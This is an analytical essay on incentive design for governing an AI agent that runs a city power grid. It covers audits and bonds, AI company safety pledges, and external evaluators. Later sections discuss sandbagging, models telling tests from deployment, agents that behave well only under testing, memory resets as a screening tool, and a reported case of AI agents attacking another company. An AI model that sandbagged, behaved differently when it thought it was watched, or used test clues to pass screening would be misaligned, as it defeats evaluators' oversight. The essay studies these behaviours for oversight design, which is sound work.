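A limited ban is also easier to carry out than a permanent one. At a discount factor of 0.98, the utility loses about 34 from a ban of four quarters. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is about 3.4, which is just enough to deter a violation. A ban of three quarters is too short, since the expected loss is only 2.6.

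### Renegotiation

Even an overseer with a long horizon may agree to call off a shutdown. After the audit, the utility can point out that it would lose 34 in a shutdown, that residents would lose a useful agent, and that everyone would be better off forgetting the matter and starting again. This is true, and if the utility expects the argument to succeed, the threat of a shutdown won't deter it.

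*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) studies which agreements survive this kind of argument. It calls an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the parties never reach a situation that they would all exchange for another one the same equilibrium allows. A shutdown fails this test because the utility, the overseer and most residents would all rather return to normal. A punishment passes if somebody with a say in it gains from carrying it out.

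The city could replace the shutdown with four quarters of probation, during which the agent keeps running but the utility pays residents 8 of its 9 in quarterly profit. At a discount factor of 0.98, the payments are worth 30.4, so a breach with a 10% chance of detection costs the utility 3.04 on average, slightly more than the 3 it gains. Residents now have a reason to oppose forgiveness. The utility accepts probation because earning 1 a quarter for a year and 9 a quarter afterwards is better than losing the authorisation.

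The utility would be tempted to cheat again during probation, when it has little profit left to lose. If a second breach restarts the four quarters, being caught in the first quarter costs the utility only 7.4. With a 10% chance of being caught, its expected loss is 0.74, which would not deter it from cheating to gain 3. The overseer should therefore audit every quarter of probation. As with the bond, someone with no share in the payments should decide whether a breach occurred.

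### Promises that no contract can state

Some of what the city wants is hard to put into terms. It may want the utility to treat complaints seriously, which an inspector can recognise but a court could not easily measure. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, studied agreements in which one side promises a discretionary bonus for good work and the other side relies on the promise because both want to continue. In the simplest case, the largest bonus that a party can credibly promise is

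*δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (joint gain per period),

where the joint gain is what the two sides earn together beyond what they would earn apart.

If the agent is worth 9 a quarter to the utility and 4 to the city, the joint gain is 13 a quarter. At a discount factor of 0.74, the city can credibly promise a bonus of up to about 36. At 0.49 the limit is about 12, and in a known last quarter it is zero. If the city promised more than the limit, it would be better off keeping the money and letting the relationship end.

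Only the joint gain matters because payments can shift it between the parties. They can also settle a disappointing quarter with a payment instead of damaging a relationship that benefits them both. Levin shows that the best agreements of this kind can use the same terms every period, which leaves the parties nothing to gain by renegotiating. The probation payments follow the same idea.

### Punishing an innocent utility

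*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members cannot see one another's sales. They see only the market price, which falls when a member cheats but also when demand is weak. To deter cheating, the cartel has to respond to a low price with a price war. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough, and they end after a fixed time.

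An overseer with noisy evidence is in a similar position. Suppose its audits prove a breach in 10% of the quarters when the utility commits one, but also wrongly find one in 2% of the quarters when it keeps the terms. A breach then raises the risk of punishment by 8 percentage points instead of 10, and the ban has to last five quarters rather than the four that were enough without false findings.

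An honest utility is also banned about once every twelve years, which lowers the total value of its authorisation from 450 to about 411. If every finding led to a permanent ban, the value would roughly halve, to 227. Permanent bans deter far more strongly than the city needs, and when the evidence is noisy they do great damage to honest deployers. A fair appeal process that removed most false findings would help the city as well as the utility, because it would allow a shorter ban.

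### Auditing by past record

A national regulator has many deployers to watch and can impose only limited fines. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, found that such a regulator does better by basing its inspections on each firm's compliance record.

Suppose the law caps the fine at 5. To deter a breach worth 3 by fines alone, the regulator has to audit more than 60% of the time. Instead, it sorts deployers into two groups:

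- **Good record.** The regulator audits 5% of the time. A deployer caught breaking the terms pays the fine and moves to the watch list.
- **Watch list.** The regulator audits 25% of the time. A deployer that passes an audit has a 60% chance of returning to the good group.

A deployer on the watch list would gain 3 this quarter by breaking the terms, but it would face a 25% chance of an audit and a fine of 5, so its expected net gain would be 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1.75. If it complies, it has a 15% chance of returning to the good group. At a discount factor of 0.98, being in the good group is worth 12.7 more than being on the watch list, so that chance is worth about 1.9. The deployer complies because 1.9 is more than 1.75. The fine alone would deter it only if the audit rate were more than twice as high.

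Deployers spend about a quarter of their time on the watch list, and the regulator audits 10% of the time on average. If the regulator instead picked a quarter of the deployers and permanently audited them just over 60% of the time, it would get the same amount of compliance but would have to audit 15% of the time on average.

But deployers in the good group break the terms every quarter, because the only reason to want to be there is that audits are rare. Harrington's scheme gets more compliance out of a small budget and a weak fine, but it still leaves the terms unenforced three-quarters of the time. Full compliance requires a watch list that is unpleasant even for an honest deployer. The probation payments described above, where the law allows them, would deter breaches in the good group at an audit rate of 10%.

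Current rules make little use of a firm's record in deciding how often to audit it. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, India's data-protection rules require firms classed as significant to have an independent audit every year, whatever their record. The EU's AI Act, as Burnat and Davidson note, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. That would give a regulator a record to work from. However, if the record determines how often the regulator audits a firm, the firm has a reason to falsify it, so some audits should remain random for everyone.

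### Residents who stop taking part

Residents have a choice every quarter too. A household will keep staking on "halt" while

*k* ≤ *h* × *C*,

where *k* is the cost of taking part, *h* the chance that the overseer finds the agent harmed it, and *C* the compensation. At the earlier figures of 5% and $2,000, taking part is worth $100 a quarter. If reading the terms and placing a stake takes an evening that the household values at $40, it takes part. If the overseer admits only a third of real harms, taking part is worth $33 and the household stays at home.

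As objectors drop out, net support for the agent rises, and so does its compute. Fewer people are left to challenge a ruling, so the overseer can deny harm more easily. Objectors have another reason to leave first, because under the 2026 settlement rule they lose their stakes every time the agent runs.

Backers mostly get nothing for staking if the agent runs, and each is one of thousands, so many may not bother. If too few stake, support falls below the participation floor and the agent stops, even though nobody objects to it. The city could offer standing stakes, which renew automatically until the household withdraws them. These should lapse after any proven breach, so that everyone has to decide again and approval doesn't become permanent.

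*Trust or Check?* (2026) models a repeated game between users and developers in which users adjust their trust in a system according to its past performance. It tracks how trust and developer behaviour change together under different regulatory regimes. The model's regulators do not adapt, so it cannot show what happens when the overseer starts to forgive violations.

### A city that cannot bind its successor

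The arguments so far assume that the city keeps the same rules for years, but the council that writes them may lose the next election. Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, study a designer who can commit to the rules for the current period but not for later ones.

Suppose the agent is worth either 9 or 4 a quarter to the utility, and only the utility knows which. The city asks the utility for the value and promises to charge a fee of 2 this quarter whatever the answer. Next quarter's council, which has made no promise, will charge as much as the utility has admitted it can pay. A utility that reports 9 will then pay 5 more than one that reports 4, a difference worth about 4.9 in today's money. If the agent is worth 9, the utility will therefore report 4 unless the city pays it that much to tell the truth. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

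Doval and Skreta prove that such a designer need only consider rules under which the party reports truthfully to the mechanism, and the mechanism passes on only a belief about the party for the designer to act on later. The designer must therefore also decide how much it should know in later periods. For the grid, an escrow agent could collect the utility's accounts, check that the bond is large enough to deter a breach, and publish only the result. The record of breaches should stay public, because the city wants its successors to act on it.

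Limited commitment also affects when the city should reward the utility. In Ray's model, one side can bind itself to the current agreement and the other can cheat, and the best agreements eventually settle into the terms that the side able to cheat likes most. The city could charge a new deployer a fee of 3 a quarter for the first year and nothing after that. The utility would then have more to lose later, and a company that planned to cheat once and reappear under another name would have to pay the fees again.

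### A pledge that its maker could rewrite

AI companies have made several public promises since 2023, and the condition for compliance can be used to examine what a company would have lost by breaking each one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

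Anthropic had posted no bond and faced no fine for breaking its pledge. It could have gained a great deal by breaking it, since pausing while rivals continued might have lost it much of its market. It risked losing the trust of customers, staff and governments. Outsiders would have noticed if it had failed to pause, but Anthropic itself largely judged whether its safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic could change the pledge instead of breaking it, and nobody outside the company had to consent to the new policy. The parties in Farrell and Maskin's model, by contrast, need one another's agreement to renegotiate. The change does not seem to have done Anthropic severe commercial damage. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported in November that the company was preparing what could be the largest stock-market flotation ever. This is weak evidence, since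 nobody knows how the company would have done with the old pledge in place.

A pledge modeled on the grid agent's terms would last for a stated period, and changing it early would require the consent of someone who benefits from it. A company could also deposit money with a third party, which would pay it out if the company continued without the promised safeguards. The deposit would have to be enormous to match the value of continuing to compete, but even a smaller one would make quietly revising the pledge more expensive.

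### The White House accord

The White House accord has no penalties or supervising agency, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, so any of its six signatories that broke it would lose only its reputation and the benefits of having no binding law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, and that possibility could deter breaches.

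The threat of a new law is weak against any one company, because the law would apply to all six. Suppose binding rules would cost each company 30, and one company's breach makes them 5 percentage points more likely. The breach then has an expected cost of 9 to the six companies together, but only 1.5 to the company responsible, which will break the accord if it gains 3 by doing so. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president has described the arrangement as "self-policing", which weakens the threat further. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027.

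The companies have since made some breaches easier to see by setting deadlines. Reuters reported that they agreed at a meeting on 3 December to announce a process for internal controls by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Journalists can report a missed deadline the next day, but they cannot easily tell whether a company that meets the deadlines has set up controls that work. The accord therefore gives companies a stronger reason to appoint an auditor than to find a demanding one.

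Ordinary law may deter more than the accord does. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general said the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit could cost OpenAI money whether or not it keeps its voluntary promises, and in that way it resembles the liability outside the grid scheme.

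### Promises to admit evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its progress and committed his company to admitting independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Both companies have since acted, but on different terms.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team's six members use company hardware and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions.

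OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work inside the company for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's promise.

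If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI has faced some public criticism for falling short and little else. Both companies made pledges, but Anthropic's did not depend on what others did, so Anthropic was not threatening to withdraw its own evaluators if OpenAI gave evaluators less access. OpenAI's pledge was also loosely worded, which makes a breach hard to prove, because OpenAI can say that its evaluators receive what each assessment needs.

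The agreements with the evaluators are more precise than the pledges. Apollo's team can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which slightly discourages secrecy. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

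Short contracts create their own last-period problem, because once the pilot ends the company has no evaluator to fear. Until then, the evaluator has the usual interest in being rehired. METR does not accept payment, but NDTV notes that AI companies give it access and computing credits, which it could lose. In November, shortly before the planned flotation, it nevertheless published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding was unwelcome enough to suggest that the risk of losing access had not silenced METR.

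Letting evaluators see unreleased models and talk to engineers can help a company make a credible promise even when no penalty applies. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post about bargaining between future AI systems, defines commitment ability as the ability to give others an accurate picture of one's intentions and future behaviour. Evaluators with this access provide part of that picture.

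### Promises to slow down

Pacing is harder to enforce than access, because a company that keeps its promise loses ground to one that does not. Suppose two companies each earn 9 a quarter if both hold back, and 6 if both race. A company that races alone earns 12. If its rival notices after one quarter and races too, holding back is worthwhile when

3 ≤ 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*), that is, when *δ* is at least 0.5.

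If the rival needs *n* quarters to notice, the condition becomes *δ*ⁿ ≥ 0.5. The quarterly discount factor then has to be at least 0.84 for a one-year lag and 0.92 for a two-year lag. With a one-year lag, even a modest chance each quarter that the current products become obsolete would be enough to break the agreement. A company that believes a year's lead would win the market for good has no later punishment to fear, so it has the same incentives as in the last period.

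Both companies racing is also always an equilibrium. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a related coordination game between firms with one good and one bad equilibrium, and point out that a statute can remove the bad one by setting a mandatory minimum. Voluntary pledges can at most help companies reach the good one.

Amodei's call did not set a speed, so no one could prove a breach. METR's estimate does not prove one either, because it compares Anthropic's progress with a year earlier, and most of that year came before the call. Anthropic also removed details from the report. Those details would let rivals verify a slowdown, but they could also help them speed up. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what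 drove the speedup could help others go faster.

OpenAI has proposed a measure that might avoid this problem. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November the company published data on how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, and asked others to do the same. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text. A company could publish this figure without revealing how it achieved it, and rivals could see a sudden improvement within months. But the figure would miss improvements from later training. A company could hold its perplexity steady and race at that stage instead, so a pacing agreement would need to measure later training too.

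## When the agent itself responds to incentives

So far, the terms have shaped the incentives of parties with money, a job or a reputation to lose. The grid agent has none of these, but its training may have left it with aims that differ from both the utility's and the city's, so it could cut power to protected districts while the utility is trying to comply. Fining the utility would still help by giving it a reason to choose and test its agent carefully, but the fine would not affect the agent directly.

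### Old tools and a new kind of party

An agent that owns nothing is judgment-proof, so bonds, fines and liability have to fall on the utility. The threat of exclusion also deters the agent less than the utility. The utility will still be there to lose the profit from later quarters, but the developer may retrain or replace the agent after a breach, in which case the version that broke the terms no longer exists to lose anything.

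In return, software gives the designer options that nobody has with a company.

| What people can do to the agent | What becomes easier | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Copy it | Learning about every copy by watching one | Getting a second opinion, because copies share the same faults |
| Test it before it runs | Rejecting bad agents in advance | Trusting a good result, if the agent can recognise a test |
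| Retrain it | Correcting it after a breach | Judging it by its past record |
| Reset its memory | Hiding whether a task is a test | Deterring it with punishments it no longer remembers |
| Reward it in training | Paying for honesty, since the rewards cost no money | Keeping control of the incentives, which the developer sets |

A training reward is a number in a program, so a developer can make it as large as it likes for free. This solves problems that are expensive to solve with people. The inspector's reward of 12.5 for proving a breach would come out of the city's budget, and the farmers' fees for the drainage ditch fell 10 short of its cost. But the city and the utility usually do not train the model, and the reward has no further effect on it once training stops.

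### Honesty and obedience together

Bergemann and colleagues built the weak-monitor example described earlier on a general framework for governing agents of this kind. In this framework, an agent's type consists of its preferences and its capabilities, which include the actions it can carry out and what it can find out about the world. The designer is uncertain about both the preferences and the capabilities.

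The agent first reports its type. A report can be anything the designer observes before deployment, such as test scores, an interview or behaviour during a trial period. Following set rules, the designer then recommends a plan and attaches rewards or prohibitions to actions. Next, the agent learns something the designer cannot see, such as whether a storm is about to overload a power line, and then acts.

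An agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. A grid agent that can plan for a winter peak can deliberately fail a test of that skill, but an agent without the skill cannot pass. Economists have long studied settings in which a party can withhold evidence but not invent it, and Tirole assumed the same of his supervisor.

The rules must make the agent both report honestly and obey the recommendation. Deterring each violation separately is not enough, because an agent may still gain by committing both. Suppose the city closely watches any agent that scores well at rerouting power and leaves weak scorers alone. A strong agent might gain nothing by rerouting power under close watch, or by deliberately scoring badly and then obeying. It could still gain by deliberately scoring badly and then rerouting power unwatched.

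Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. Any outcome that a set of rules can produce in equilibrium can also be produced by simpler rules under which the agent truthfully reports its type and follows a plan it is able to carry out. The simpler rules apply the strategy that an agent of the reported type would have used under the original rules. This creates no new lies, because a stronger agent can send any report that a weaker one can. A designer can therefore search only among rules that reward honesty and obedience. Like their peer-scoring result, the theorem guarantees that good behaviour is an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that it is the only one.

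### Which behaviour rewards can produce

Even if rewards were free and unlimited, they could not produce every kind of behaviour. Suppose the city wants the agent to cut power to a protected district in an emergency and at no other time. The overseer sees the cut but cannot tell whether the emergency was real, so any penalty has to apply to every cut. The table shows what each of two possible agents gains from a cut, before any penalty.

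| | Gain from a cut on a normal day | Gain from a cut in an emergency | Penalty that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 | 5 | Anything between 3 and 5 |
| Agent B | 3 | 1 | None |

With a penalty of 4, agent A cuts only in an emergency. No penalty works for agent B, because it would have to be at least 3 to prevent cuts on normal days and at most 1 to allow cuts in an emergency. A suitable penalty exists only if the agent's total gain, before any penalty, is at least as high when it follows the city's plan as when it swaps the two actions. Agent A gains 5 from following the plan and 3 from swapping, while agent B gains 1 from following the plan and 3 from swapping. With more than two situations, the same must hold for every way of passing the actions round in a cycle, which is why economists call the condition cyclical monotonicity.

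A second condition of the same form covers the agent's report. Suppose the city wants to give a careful agent broad permissions and a careless one narrow permissions, but either could pass for the other. Broad permissions are worth 2 more than narrow ones to the careful agent and 6 more to the careless agent, which would use them to cut protected districts. A bonus for accepting narrow permissions would have to be at least 6 to attract the careless agent and at most 2 to avoid attracting the careful one, so no bonus works. If broad permissions were worth 6 more to the careful agent and 2 more to the careless one, any bonus between 2 and 6 would lead each to choose the permissions the city intends for it.

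Nested cyclical monotonicity, as Bergemann and colleagues call it, combines a condition on actions, which must hold for each type, with a condition on reports, which must hold across types. They calculate the gain from a false report by assuming the agent then takes its best action, which covers agents that lie and then disobey. They prove that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient when rewards depend on the report and the action. A computer can quickly check whether a particular plan meets them, but finding the best plan is harder.

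Better information helps in cases where larger rewards do not. If the overseer could verify every emergency, it could set separate penalties for normal days and emergencies, and agent B would follow the plan too.

Tests help with the second condition, because it applies only where agents can imitate one another in a circle. If the broad permissions require a test that only the careful agent can pass, the careless agent cannot get them. The careful agent could still hide its ability, but a large enough bonus for passing removes its reason to do so.

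### When a capable agent plays dumb

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower after being told that a high score would bring restrictions. To study which rules lead to sandbagging, they reuse the weak-monitor model, in which cuts range from 0 to 1 and the agent is biased toward cutting too much. The agent's capability is the largest cut it can carry out, and the city caps cuts based on the agent's test result.

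If the city knew the agent's bias *b*, it would set the cap at 1 − *b*, or at the agent's capability if that was lower. A more biased agent would get a tighter cap. The table gives the caps for three agents under two assumptions about how bias and capability are related, using formulas that Bergemann and colleagues plot.

| Capability | Bias, if it falls with capability | Best cap | Bias, if it rises with capability | Best cap |
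|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If bias falls with capability, the strongest agent gets the loosest cap and has no reason to hide its strength. Testing then works as well as if the city knew every agent's capability and bias. If bias rises with capability, the strongest agent would get a cap of 0.70 if it tested honestly and 0.78 if it passed itself off as the middle one. Testing then adds nothing, and the city's best option is to give every agent the same cap, which would be about 0.75 if capabilities were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If bias first rises and then falls, the city should give agents in the middle range the same cap and relax it only for agents that prove to be very capable.

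These results assume that the city knows how bias changes with capability, which nobody knows for current models. They also assume that the city's only tool is the cap. By the condition on reports, a bonus for a high score would solve the problem, since a weaker agent could not claim it. But the developer would have to provide that bonus during training, while a city or a regulator mostly controls permissions.

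The agent's incentives affect the safety ceiling that outside evaluators set in Chandra and colleagues' scheme. If a high score on a test of dangerous abilities lowers the ceiling, the agent gets more compute by failing the test. The evaluators could set one ceiling for every agent in the same role, or use methods that do not depend on the agent's cooperation. Bergemann and colleagues mention one such method, adding a little random noise to a model's internal workings, which can bring out abilities it was hiding.

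Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is "ultimately static". It can treat a long series of actions as one large choice, but the designer fixes the rules at the start. In a scheme that renews every quarter, the city would revise the permissions after seeing what the agent did. An agent that showed its full ability in spring might face a tighter cap in summer, which is the ratchet effect again. Bergemann and colleagues leave this to future work, so nobody has yet shown that their results hold across renewals.

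### Play or ask, trust or oversee

A second line of work concerns decisions made while the agent is running. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) takes a trained model whose behaviour is fixed and adds a choice at every step. The agent either carries out its proposed action ("plays") or asks, and at the same time a human either trusts the agent or oversees it. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

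If the agent acts without asking, the human cannot intervene, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask. Overman and Bayati deliberately assumed this to study what would lead an agent to defer when nobody can force it to.

Their results rely on the interaction being a potential game. In such a game, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a party's payoff whenever that party alone changes its behaviour. They also assume that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. A dispatcher who values requests because they keep her informed would violate this "ask-burden" assumption.

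To see why the first theorem holds, suppose the agent gains 2 by playing instead of asking in some situation. The potential then rises by 2, and the human's payoff changes by 2 plus any change in the human's separate benefit, which by assumption is not negative. So whenever the agent gains from more autonomy in a single situation, the human does not lose.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both sides the same reward, which makes the theorem obvious. Overman and Bayati present the assumptions as a specification for designers to meet, but a city cannot easily check whether an agent meets them. They also show that if each side's reward differs from the shared one by at most *κ* per step, the human can lose at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. With *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, that is 40, so the guarantee becomes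 weak over long tasks.

The second theorem covers a shared reward with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If at least one pair of strategies avoids all unsafe actions, then the safe pair with the lowest combined penalty for asking and overseeing is stable, because neither side can lower that penalty alone without making the pair unsafe.

There can also be a bad equilibrium. The table gives the shared payoff for one unsafe proposal, using the penalty of 50 and costs of 0.1 each from Overman and Bayati's first experiment.

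| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Both sides do best when the agent asks and the human oversees. But if the human always trusts, asking only lowers the agent's payoff, and if the agent always plays, overseeing only lowers the human's. Neither gains by changing alone, so the top-left cell, where the agent plays and the human trusts, is also an equilibrium. This is the over-reliance on AI that Overman and Bayati set out to prevent. Their theory guarantees that two sides learning independently will reach an equilibrium, but not that it will be the safe one.

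### Two experiments

In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths on a 10 by 12 grid, then put lava across the paths in three places without retraining it. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the route, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. During training, the share of runs that hit lava fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds. The rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%, as the agent asked and the human oversaw near the lava, and the agent acted alone elsewhere.

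The second experiment used 144 office-style tasks based on ToolEmu, a set of simulations in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. In one task, a user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without giving an amount or saying whether to buy or sell. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned separately, one as the agent and the other as the human. The table shows how often each stepped in, averaged over ten training runs.

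| | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

On 30 tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. The two models found the good equilibrium without communicating, probably helped by the random choices that training forced them to make. However, the "human" was a language model that never got tired or complacent, and Overman and Bayati built the tasks so that oversight in a risky step always prevented harm. Both models also received the same reward, so the experiment did not test an agent with aims of its own. Overman and Bayati describe trials with real people as important future work.

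### When the agent knows more than its overseer

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides. The human knows what she wants, and the agent knows how good its proposal is. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show a broken bracket that the operator cannot see. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and she puts the chance of a fault at 30%. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked.

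The robot knows about the danger and shares the operator's goals, but asking costs 100 and would change nothing. It therefore does not ask, and the stack falls even though the harm was avoidable.

The solution is for both sides to understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault. A request then raises the operator's estimate of the risk from 30% to 100%, and she stops the grab if she minds accidents enough. The robot puts the chance that she does at 50%. Asking is worthwhile if that chance is above 100/840, or about 12%. This shared rule gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 compared with never asking. The operator's initial estimate of the risk does not affect whether asking is worthwhile, because the request replaces it.

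The dispatcher can infer danger from a request for approval only if requests are rare. If the grid agent asked for approval of every plan, she would learn nothing from a request and would go back to her initial estimate. The terms could list the conditions under which the agent must ask, and the overseer could audit whether it asked when those conditions applied.

Without such a rule, the operator can learn from experience, but that means waiting for accidents. The robot could also ask now, knowing she will ignore it, so that she takes its later requests seriously. In Tong's model, with a discount factor of 0.9, this is better than never asking if the chance that she would want to stop is above about 13%. Tong proves these results for a simplified model, without experiments, and does not determine the best strategy over many rounds.

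### Tests that look like the real thing

An agent that does not share the city's goals has a reason to behave well in tests and badly afterwards. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a designer who cannot restrict or punish an agent, but can erase its memory between tasks, which game theorists call imperfect recall, and make tests look identical to real work. An agent that cannot tell tests from deployment has to behave the same way in both.

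In their model, the agent may be aligned or misaligned. A misaligned agent gets *R* from misbehaving in deployment and −1 from behaving well there. It gets 0 if the designer does not deploy it. The designer runs *N* tests and deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all of them. If the agent behaves well with probability *p* each time, its expected payoff is

*p*ᴺ × (*R*(1 − *p*) − *p*),

which is highest when *p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). For *R* = 4, this gives the following results.

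| Number of tests | Chance of behaving well each time | Chance that a misaligned agent passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 73% | 4% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% |

More tests make a misaligned agent behave better but also make it more likely to fail at least one. Its good behaviour never exceeds *R*/(*R* + 1), here 80%, because beyond that point it would rather not be deployed. Unlike the utility, the agent cannot refuse to take part, but it can fail a test on purpose.

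Whether the city should reject every misaligned agent depends on the stakes. If an unfair plan does ten times as much harm as a fair plan does good, an agent is worth deploying only if it behaves well at least 91% of the time, so the city should screen out misaligned agents. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold falls to 50%, and even a misaligned agent that behaves well 80% of the time is worth deploying. To get that behaviour, the city would commit to deploying any agent that passed nearly 80% of its tests. Without that commitment, a city that gained from deploying misaligned agents would deploy them whatever the test results, and the agents would have no reason to behave well.

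The city can screen an agent without commitment if the agent has no memory of earlier tests. If the agent can remember, the city can keep it unsure whether it is being tested by choosing the number of tests at random, but the city must then keep its promise to deploy at a point where a misaligned agent would certainly misbehave. Chen and colleagues prove that if the city cannot commit to this, it does no better by testing than by deciding on its initial beliefs alone. Resetting the agent's memory therefore substitutes for a commitment that the city may be unable to make.

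### Models that notice they are being tested

Models are becoming better at telling tests from real use. Bergemann and colleagues cite Needham and others (2025), who found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of deployment at rates well above chance. They also cite Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, according to which Claude Opus 5 can tell the two apart when asked but rarely says so in more realistic tests.

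Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works when the agent has imperfect clues about whether it is being tested, given enough tests and provided that every clue it might see in deployment also appears in some tests. The number of tests needed can be very large. Suppose a clue that suggests deployment appears in 95% of real tasks and 5% of tests. With *R* = 4, a misaligned agent behaves well whenever the clue is missing, and passes 20 tests 36% of the time instead of 0.4%. The city would need about 400 tests to bring the agent's chance of passing back to about 0.5%. It would need about 20,000 if the clue appeared in only one test in a thousand, and no number would be enough if the clue never appeared in a test.

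The city should therefore concentrate on making some of its tests indistinguishable from real work. For example, it could replay logged data from past storms in the format the agent receives on a live grid. In a simulated storm, the city also knows whether the emergency is real, so it can judge a plan more easily than an inspector can afterwards. But an agent that keeps notes from day to day could recognise a replay, so the utility would have to give up some of the agent's useful memory.

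Chen and colleagues leave out what happens after an agent fails a test. The agent has less reason to behave well if the developer would replace it with another that has similar aims. Chen and colleagues do note that repeatedly simulating an agent and altering its memory could be unethical if AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally.

### Whether models have preferences at all

All of this assumes that the agent wants certain outcomes and acts to get them. One objection is that current models have no stable preferences and only continue text in ways that training has reinforced. If so, no rule can be incentive-compatible for the agent, because without stable preferences, no choice is best for it.

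Bergemann and colleagues reply that preferences may be no more than a compact description of consistent behaviour, which is how economists often treat human preferences. They cite Chen and others (2023), who found that GPT models' choices when dividing up a budget often passed standard tests of consistency, and Mazeika and others (2025), who found that larger models' choices between pairs of options were more consistent and fitted a single ranking better. Bergemann and colleagues also predict that commercial pressure will make future systems more coherent.

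The preferences that researchers measure can change with the prompt. Bergemann and colleagues accept this and suggest reading their results as holding for a given prompt. An agent can also respond to incentives without having any goal. If developers retrain models whose misconduct they detect, the misconduct that remains will be the kind they miss, whether or not the models understand why. Singh and others (2026) found that when models cheated on coding tasks, their written reasoning often contained no explicit plan to deceive.

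The evidence, including the coding model trained with an auditor, supports treating models as responsive to rewards in training. There is much weaker evidence that models look ahead, keep the same goals in every setting and weigh the consequences of a threat. Rewards in training do not depend on any of these abilities. Memory resets defend against an agent that plans ahead, and a city that uses them on an agent that does not plan loses little, because such an agent has no strategy for passing the tests. An agent without lasting goals will not behave better because the city threatens to shut it down, so the terms should not rely on that threat.

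If the utility can change what the agent pursues by rewriting its instructions, a test under one prompt is weak evidence of how the agent will behave under another. An agent that treated districts fairly when told to keep the grid stable might not do so when told to earn as much as possible from spare capacity. The compute licence should therefore specify the instructions as well as the model, and the utility should have to repeat the tests before changing the instructions.

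## Protecting the voters from the agent they govern

Residents decide whether anyone signs the agent's licence, and the agent may talk to them every day. It could explain a power cut to an angry shopkeeper or tell households how much they saved last month. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the agent cannot vote because it has no money to stake. But it can still change what residents want, which Chandra and colleagues call the deepest problem their design leaves open.

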